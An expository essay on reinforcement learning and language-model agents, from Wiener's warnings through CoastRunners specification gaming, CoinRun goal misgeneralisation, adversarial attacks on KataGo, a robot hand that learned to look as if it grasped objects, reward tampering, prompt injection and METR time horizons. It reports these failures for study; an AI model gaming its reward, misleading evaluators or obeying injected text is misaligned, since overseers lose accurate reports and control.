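When R1 put a cable in the wrong place, someone at DEC could find the rule responsible and change it. A developer who disliked AlphaGo's 37th move could not have done the same, because nobody had written a rule for that position. People had written instructions only for how to search, how to adjust the weights and how to determine who wins at Go. The move also depended on the values of millions of weights, and no single weight corresponded to a reason for playing it.

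Researchers could partly see how these programs worked. The search tree showed which replies AlphaGo had considered and how it rated them. Tesauro had also found patterns in TD-Gammon's weights that roughly matched features an expert might have designed. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Google, working with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, found that they could predict many human chess concepts, such as whether a king was safe, from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. This shows that the network contained the information, but is weaker evidence about how the program used it. But nobody could list the situations in which one of these agents would play badly, and researchers later found simple tactics that beat even superhuman Go programs.

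Developers relied on testing instead, and in games they could test a great deal. The goal was also unusually easy to state, since a win at Go is exactly what the developers wanted, while a household robot has no such score. Even in Atari, though, DeepMind changed the goal slightly by counting every gain as 1 point and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would work in every game. DQN therefore received the same reward for a small prize as for a large one.

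Learning also took a vast amount of experience. DQN trained on about 38 days of play per game, while the human tester had two hours. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. The comparison with the tester is a little unfair, because the tester already knew what a ladder and a key were, but it does show that the agents lacked this kind of knowledge.

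These agents also had trouble applying what they learned to other tasks. DQN used the same design and settings for all 49 games, but DeepMind trained a new network for each, and Plaat notes that a network trained on one Atari game couldn't play another well. AlphaZero likewise needed separate training for chess, shogi and Go. One later exception was DeepMind's Gato (2022), a single network that handled hundreds of games and robot tasks, but it mostly copied examples from agents that had each learned one task. Reinforcement learning became more widely useful when developers applied it to language models, which already had broad knowledge from text.

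Tesauro recognized in 1995 that games were a convenient place to start because a program can simulate a board perfectly and play on it as often as needed. A trading program has only a limited amount of market history to learn from. Robots learn even more slowly, and their mistakes can break things. DQN lost thousands of games of Breakout while it learned, but each loss used only some computer time. A car that learned to drive in the same way would have to crash before it could learn to avoid crashing, unless its developers first built a good enough simulator to train it in.

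## When the reward is not what people wanted

Most jobs have no measure of success as clear as a win at Go, so somebody has to invent a score. A learning agent may then raise that score in ways the inventor never considered. Norbert Wiener described this danger in 1960, when the best example of a learning machine was still Samuel's checkers program.

### Wiener's argument

Many people at the time believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, so its makers can always step in and change what it does. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought this belief was false and led people to dismiss real dangers. His argument has three premises:

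1. A learning machine can find strategies that its makers did not foresee. Wiener's evidence was that a checkers program could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, and that people who had played against such programs thought they showed originality.
2. It can act faster than people can understand what it is doing. They may be able to explain any machine's behaviour in the end, but by then the machine may have finished.
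3. The purpose that people give it may leave out something they care about. Wiener recalled "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

If all three hold, even a machine with an off switch can do great harm before anyone knows there is a reason to turn it off. Wiener compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but can't stand up because the body sends back no information about its position.

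His main example was a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear attack. It couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to train it on a war game, as armies train their officers. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win a "nominal victory on points" that destroyed the country.

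Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. The owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The war example depends on all three premises, but the factory example depends on little more than the third. The owner had six months to count the unsold bottles, so the trouble comes from choosing a bad target and not checking the warehouse. Wiener's well-known warning, that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, was about machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene.

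The worry came as computers were spreading quickly. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. In a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that a machine may give people what they ask for but "won't tell you what to ask for". He also said he would be surprised if nobody was considering learning machines for nuclear decisions. He wanted computers to work out what would happen if somebody pushed the button in various circumstances, and especially when not to push it.

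### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in the same journal four months later. In the part of his reply reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified.

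Samuel held this view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's explanation of how his own program could beat him. The program used only what a person could know, but its memory and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel allowed one exception, a machine that was as complex as the brain and acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

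In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel also objected to blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener had said in the 1964 interview that if people let machines outsmart them, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." He might have agreed with Samuel about who was to blame.

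Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their language suggests. Samuel was attacking the idea of a machine with a will, but neither the bottle factory nor the war machine needs one. His "subsidiary intentions" are also compatible with Wiener's argument, since a machine could derive a disastrous one from a goal that looked harmless. If an analysis takes a person years, nobody can check it before the machine acts on it. By 1981, few learning programs had controlled anything important, so the lack of disasters was weak evidence for either side.

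### A boat that kept turning in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a good example of Wiener's third premise. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about motorboat racing. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in a set of racing tests.

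The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never had to finish the race, and it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

As a made-up example, suppose each target is worth 10 points and a full race passes 40 of them, so finishing earns 400. A lap of the lagoon earns 30, so 14 laps earn 420, and the boat can keep circling until time runs out.

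This is specification gaming, scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat as a problem of reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards along the way because the final one is too rare to learn from. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward depends on the change in some measure of progress, such as distance along the course, so the boat gains reward when it moves forward and loses it when it falls back. Over a full circle, these gains and losses cancel out, apart from the effect of discounting.

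Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a more general cause in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often write their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, so the reward mixes what they want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. Hitting targets was supposed to be part of racing well, but the score rewarded it as an end in itself.

A better choice of score may help only up to a point. A substitute reward is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that if an agent can use any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, a substitute that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so expresses no preference. Useful unhackable substitutes do exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose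 from. Even when a substitute is hackable, an agent might never find the harmful way to raise it.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a game where a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated many different levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising moves. But in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

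The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was right. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

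The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward and helped train the actor. The critic gave high values to screens near the end of a level, whether or not they showed a coin. To find out what the actor had learned, the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so the actor and critic had learned different wrong goals.

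Three other tests produced similar results:

- An agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner.
- Another learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- A third earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

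It is hard to tell objectively whether an agent has a goal, so Langosco and colleagues proposed a test. It compares two explanations of a recorded path, one in which the agent is pursuing a goal and one in which it is following a fixed rule without a goal. If the first explanation fits better and the agent still earns little reward, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised a path and got lost. The calculation is impractical for a game as large as CoinRun, so the researchers had to rely on experiments such as the passable wall there.

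Once people knew about the CoinRun fault, they could easily reduce it. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could find coins anywhere if, in training, they appeared at random positions in the rightmost 20% of the level. The fault was harder to fix in the maze, where the agent still used location as a guide until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

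*CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that avoided the mistake by letting the agent keep learning in the new levels, without any extra reward information. This helps if an agent can explore before it has to act, but not if it must act correctly the first time it faces an unfamiliar situation.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, had the right reward and kept playing to win. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by playing against itself, and it was far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it.

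This opponent, called an adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to find out how KataGo would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones that searched more deeply.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This is weak evidence that KataGo played badly, because those rules count stones that human players would agree to remove as dead. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

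They trained a second adversary with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. Search below is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examined for each move.

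| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits, already much stronger than the best people | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits, over an hour on a powerful home computer | 72% | 50 |

The adversary played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games and, without a computer's help, used that strategy to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even when KataGo started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage.

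KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. A later version lost none of 50 games to the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against it, with a slightly different version of the same trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against newly trained opponents:

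| Defence | Result against new opponents |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | One opponent won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another won 91% at 512 visits with a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn | The last attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits. A separate one won 81% at 512, with under 5% of the defender's computation |
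| A different network design, the vision transformer | Ring attacks still worked |

The defences made some attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched deeply. But the defended programs still lost to attacks that used shapes people can easily learn to recognise. Since changing the network's design didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots.

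### Three different faults

The boat, the CoinRun agent and KataGo went wrong in different ways:

| Case | Did the reward match what people wanted? | Did the agent score well on it? | Did it stay competent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in the lagoon | No | Yes | Yes |
| CoinRun agent when the coin moved | Yes | No | Yes |
| KataGo with a ring of stones | Yes | No | No, in these positions |

The boat had a faulty reward, so more training would only have made it better at circling. In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal, and correcting this meant changing the levels, not the reward. KataGo had a gap in its competence. Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than such a gap, because a capable agent can use all its skill to reach a bad result. That seems right for an agent on its own, but an opponent who knows about a gap can trigger the failure whenever it helps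 them.

All three cases support Wiener's first premise, since nobody foresaw these strategies or weaknesses in detail. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before them. The boat also supports his third premise. None of the cases tests his second premise, about speed, because researchers could replay every game at leisure. The flash crash of 2010 is better evidence on that point, although it doesn't show that learning was to blame.

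No programmer intended the boat to go round in circles, and no line of CoinRun's code rewarded going right. Samuel could reply that people wrote every reward and learning rule, and that both behaviours followed from choices people made, such as where to put the coin. That is true, but it would be true of any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict what a machine will do.

### Turning the worry into experiments

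By 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligent machines. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that such extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. The six researchers, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined an accident as harm that a designer did not intend. They described five problems that people could start to study with existing systems, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

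- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot shouldn't knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it shouldn't close its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but not a stray phone, even though people can't check every decision.
- Safe exploration: it can experiment with ways to mop, but shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
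- Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Some of these concerns were older. Russell and Norvig had warned in 1995 about a vacuum cleaner that brings in dirt to clean it up, and Weld and Etzioni had tried to prevent side effects with lists of things an agent must not disturb. Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that would work without such a list, because an office contains too many kinds of things an agent could disturb, and they showed why the obvious ideas fail.

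One idea is to penalise the robot for any difference between the office's present state and its state at the start. The robot would then also try to stop other people from changing anything. Designers could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box.

Another idea is to limit the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for very little, because it gives the robot only two options. The robot might also break a vase now to give up the power to break it later.

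They also argued that reward hacking has general causes beyond careless design. One is that an agent sees only part of the world, so designers often base the reward on its sensor readings. Another is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. For example, a cleaning robot may use more bleach on days when it cleans more, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it may pour the bleach down the drain. A third is that the reward has to come from some physical device, which a capable enough agent could tamper with.

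For each problem, they suggested experiments small enough to run right away. To study side effects, a researcher could build a toy world in which an agent must move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid, and rearrange the vases for every attempt. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the work a landmark and describes some of the research that followed. One set of simple grid worlds includes a task in which a safe agent should avoid changing its surroundings in ways it can't reverse. Inverse reward design, a method that treats the reward an agent receives as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree.

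Amodei and colleagues' approach made the dangers easier to study but left open how serious they were. They conceded that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or might be correctable in testing without much harm. But they expected it to get worse as agents became more capable and acted over longer periods.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

One way to avoid writing a bad reward is not to write one. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents whose reward came from people's judgements of their behaviour. Three processes ran at the same time:

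1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and its output becomes the agent's reward.

The method assumes that a person usually prefers the clip with the higher total reward, but not always. If the reward model gives the two clips totals of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

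P = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the reward model gives two clips totals of 2 and 1, it predicts about a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to about 71%. If the person chooses the second clip, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap between the totals. The researchers trained several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models disagreed most.

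People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons for each. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained by a comparable method on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

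The method was most useful for behaviour that people can recognise but find hard to define. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant.

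A reward model learns what looks good to the person watching. In one task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from the picture and preferred clips that looked like a grasp, so training reinforced this behavior without the agent needing any concept of deception. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

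The timing of the feedback mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for Pong at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies. Its later behaviour was unlike anything in the clips used to train the reward model. Continuing to ask for comparisons reduces this problem and gives people repeated chances to correct the goal they gave the agent. This works only while they can tell good behaviour from bad, which would be hard from a two-second clip of a war game.

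### What the objections leave standing

Nearly all of these failures took place in games and simulators, where a bad strategy does no harm and researchers can watch it and start again, so they are weak evidence of how often such faults would cause harm elsewhere. But their causes aren't specific to simulators. Amodei and colleagues mention an automated design process that was supposed to make a physical circuit keep time, but instead turned it into a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Developers also have the strongest reason to use simulators when real mistakes would be terrible. That was why Wiener's war machine had to learn from a war game, and a mistake in the game's rules would have carried over into real use.

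Many of the faults were also easy to patch. Moving a few coins, adding some white lines or adding a rule about passing removed most of the trouble, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. This is good evidence that developers can correct a fault they have noticed and understood. They noticed these faults because a boat on fire is obvious on a screen and because the researchers moved the coin on purpose. The main exception is Go, where people knew exactly what the weakness was but several serious attempts to remove it failed. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that beating a patched KataGo took more computation, and they thought it plausible that much more training against such attacks could make them take too much computation to be practical.

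A more theoretical objection is that a trained agent may not want reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is best understood as something that shapes an agent during training. If a robot receives reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise and collect rubbish, but the robot need not come to value the reward signal itself. CoinRun fits this account well, because its agent learned to go right and ran past the coin, the only thing that gave reward.

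The objection weakens the prediction that a capable agent will try to seize control of its own reward signal. It doesn't change the boat example, because the boat would circle the lagoon whether it valued points, hitting targets or nothing. If the objection is right, an agent's goals are, if anything, harder to predict, because even a perfect reward wouldn't determine what the agent learns to pursue.

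People also dispute how widely the objection applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply by the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do optimise for reward. The objection fits MuZero, which plans with predicted rewards, less well than it fits the CoinRun agent. Language models are a harder case, because they can learn from text what reward is and how developers use it to train them.

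## Language models that act through tools

A language model, a large neural network that predicts text, gets most of its knowledge before anyone gives it a reward. During training, it receives part of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more likely. If the model gave that token a probability p, its error is −ln p, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the error from about 1.39 to 0.69. Developers repeat this for trillions of tokens of books, websites and computer code.

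Predicting text well takes more than grammar. A model continuing "He opened the fridge and took out the" does better if it has learned what people keep in fridges. Earlier agents had no such background. SRI's team had to describe Shakey's rooms to it, and DQN started Montezuma's Revenge with no information about what ladders and keys were for. A language model learns a rough version of this knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. It also learns mistakes and can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

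### A loop around the model

By itself, a language model only produces text. In a language-model agent, a program runs the model in a loop, so that its output triggers actions and the results return as input. The ordinary software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and the loop, is its scaffold. A typical scaffold repeats these steps:

1. Send the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
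2. Receive the model's text, which may contain some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a web search.
3. Run the tool and add the result to the record.
4. Return to step 1, unless the model has given a final answer or the agent has used up its steps.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) formalized this in *ReAct*. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ) of every observation and action so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives the probability of each next action. This is close to Russell and Norvig's function from histories to actions, with a language model in place of their impossibly large table. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the agent, but it is added to the context and so affects what the model produces later.

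The trace below comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. A person wrote the original, slightly longer version as an example for the model to imitate.

| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a lettuce, clean it in the sink, then put it on the table. It may be in the fridge, so look there first | Open the fridge | A cup, an egg and two potatoes |
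| (none) | Go to the dining table | A lettuce, among other things |
| That is the lettuce. Next, take it | Take the lettuce | The agent has the lettuce |
| Next, clean it in the sink | Go to the sink and clean the lettuce | The lettuce is clean |
| Next, put it on the table | Return to the table and put the lettuce down | The task is complete |

STRIPS would have needed a statement of where the lettuce was. The agent's guess about the fridge is wrong, but general knowledge still gives it a sensible search order. The loop also lets the agent recover, because the contents of the fridge are in the context when the model produces its next action. PLANEX did something similar for Shakey by checking exact conditions after each step. A language model makes no such check unless its training or prompt leads it to.

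### WebGPT, SayCan and ReAct

Researchers had connected language models to tools before ReAct. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) learned from people's demonstrations and comparisons to answer complicated questions using a web browser. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) presented SayCan, which used a language model to choose among skills that a robot had already learned.

Unlike WebGPT, SayCan controls a robot, so its language model may suggest something sensible that the robot can't do. To account for this, SayCan multiplies the language model's estimate that a skill would help by a second network's estimate that the robot could carry it out from where it is. As a made-up example, suppose somebody has spilled a drink. The language model gives "fetch the vacuum cleaner" 0.5 and "fetch a sponge" 0.3, but the robot has a 10% chance of managing the first and an 80% chance of managing the second. The products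 are 0.05 and 0.24, so SayCan chooses the sponge. The researchers found that a better language model alone improved the robot's performance.

For their main tests, Yao and colleagues put one or two worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without training it further. They tried it on 134 ALFWorld games and on 500 instructions in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. One WebShop instruction was to find a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140.

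| Method | Success in ALFWorld | Success in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on demonstrations of the task | 37% | 29.1% |
| PaLM producing actions only | 45% | 30.1% |
| PaLM producing thoughts and actions | 71% | 40.0% |
| Human experts | not tested | 59.6% |

A model given one or two examples beat two agents trained on much more data. The ALFWorld agent in the first row, BUTLER, had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. The WebShop agent had learned from 1,012 human shopping sessions, and reinforcement learning on another 10,587 instructions hadn't helped it.

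The ALFWorld figures are the best of several tries, though. Across six prompts, ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst result, 48%, was still better than BUTLER's best. BUTLER did better on one type of task, cooling things, where it succeeded every time. Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret had also trained GPT-2, an older and far smaller language model, on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks, and it did much better than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left it out of the comparison because it had trained on all the task types together. So the ALFWorld results are better evidence for starting with a language model than for prompting one instead of training it. On two tests of factual questions, specialised systems scored 67.5% and 89.5%, while PaLM's best results with prompts were 35.1% and 64.6%.

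The researchers examined 50 wrong answers to factual questions from ReAct and 50 from a version that reasoned without looking anything up. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures in the version without lookup and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including a common pattern in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

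Searching could also make the agent too cautious. When it had to judge the false claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, it looked up Soyuz and then the program, found that neither result mentioned the other subject, and answered that there was not enough information. Many people could have rejected the claim from memory.

### AutoGPT

In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop and gave it access to the Internet. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described it as an experiment that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". A user could type in a goal, such as starting a business, and the program would have GPT-4 divide it into tasks and attempt them one by one.

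AutoGPT became popular extremely quickly. The investment firm Sequoia Capital noted in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* that AutoGPT soon had more stars than the Python programming language on GitHub, a code-sharing site where stars work like public bookmarks. It had about 183,400 stars by April 2026, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026).

AutoGPT struggled to finish tasks and often got stuck repeating the same subtask. A copy of the project's bug-report form on GitLink uses "my AutoGPT keeps looping" as its example of a report too vague to be useful. Sequoia Capital thought that such agents could plan better than they could reliably act, and described the demonstrations as cherry-picked. Developers attributed much of the problem to limited memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so when the record of an earlier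 step no longer fits, the agent may repeat that step.

Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and a 50-step task about 8%. At 99% per step, those figures rise to 82% and 61%. An improvement that is hardly noticeable in a single answer can therefore make a long task worth delegating.

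### Training on answers that a program can check

Until 2024, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to make language models' answers fit people's preferences. OpenAI used it to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published details of a similar method four months later. Much of this training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks with tests.

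In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the text of the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the text of the other six less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If rereading its own work leads to more right answers, the model will learn to do that more often.

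If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. DQN had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never scored. A language model can often avoid this problem because its training on text already lets it solve some hard tasks some of the time.

ReAct gave an early sign that training on successful attempts could help. Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM to imitate 3,000 traces in which the agent had reached the right answer. The trained version with 8 billion weights did better than a version with 62 billion that was only prompted.

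Later work trained models on tasks that need many actions. *R³L* (2026) trains language-model agents on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks of up to 25 steps each and 4,096 WebShop tasks of up to 15. ReAct became known four years earlier for its results in the same two environments, which it achieved without training.

Long tasks raise a problem that Samuel also had with checkers, where the result of a game didn't show which moves were good. An agent that buys the wrong nightstand after 15 steps may have made only one mistake. In *R³L*, the agent reflects in words on a failed attempt and tries again, and training gives extra weight to the turning points. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going, so that individual steps can be credited. Samuel's program and TD-Gammon also used later estimates to correct earlier ones.

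Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that language models have improved at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The method is less suited to decisions such as which research idea to pursue, because people may be unable to define success precisely or may have to wait a long time to see it.

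### Coding agents, computer use and shared tools

Programming suited this kind of training very well. A coding agent searches a project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The test results give the agent feedback as it works, and during training they can also supply the reward. OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025. *OpenAI Just Laid Out Its 2026 Roadmap* (Harvey, 2025) reported that in December the company released GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for Codex tuned for long jobs across many files. Its context compaction feature condenses the record of earlier steps when it gets too long, which addresses one of AutoGPT's main weaknesses.

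Other agents operate software made for people. Anthropic introduced a "computer use" feature in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with its Operator agent in January 2025. The model receives a screenshot and produces a mouse movement, a click or some typing. The scaffold carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This method is slower than calling a tool directly, but it works with websites whose owners haven't built an interface for agents.

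Where a service does want agents to use it, the two sides need a common format. If 10 agents each need to work with 20 services, developers could have to write 200 connections. With a shared protocol, they need only 30 pieces of software, one for each agent and one for each service. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A service publishes a list of its tools, with a description of each in ordinary language and the inputs it requires. The scaffold passes the list to the model, and when the model produces a request in the right form, the scaffold sends it to the service.

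FIPA and the Semantic Web tried to solve much the same problem in the 1990s and 2000s, but they required everyone to agree on exact definitions of terms. A language model can usually work from a sentence of English. This flexibility also leaves an agent that acts on text from strangers open to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats some of that text as instructions.

### METR's time horizon

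As agents took on longer jobs, a percentage score on a fixed test became less informative. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a human expert takes, not the time the agent takes, which may be much shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then has the agent attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

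P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, it has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 33% chance at an eight-hour one. Someone who needs it to succeed at least 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of an hour or less.

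METR's first results showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a revised set of 228 tasks, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some tasks that were confusing or too easy to cheat on.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
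| January | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | No reliable figure |
| November | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The first two figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. However, the 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests included so few long tasks.

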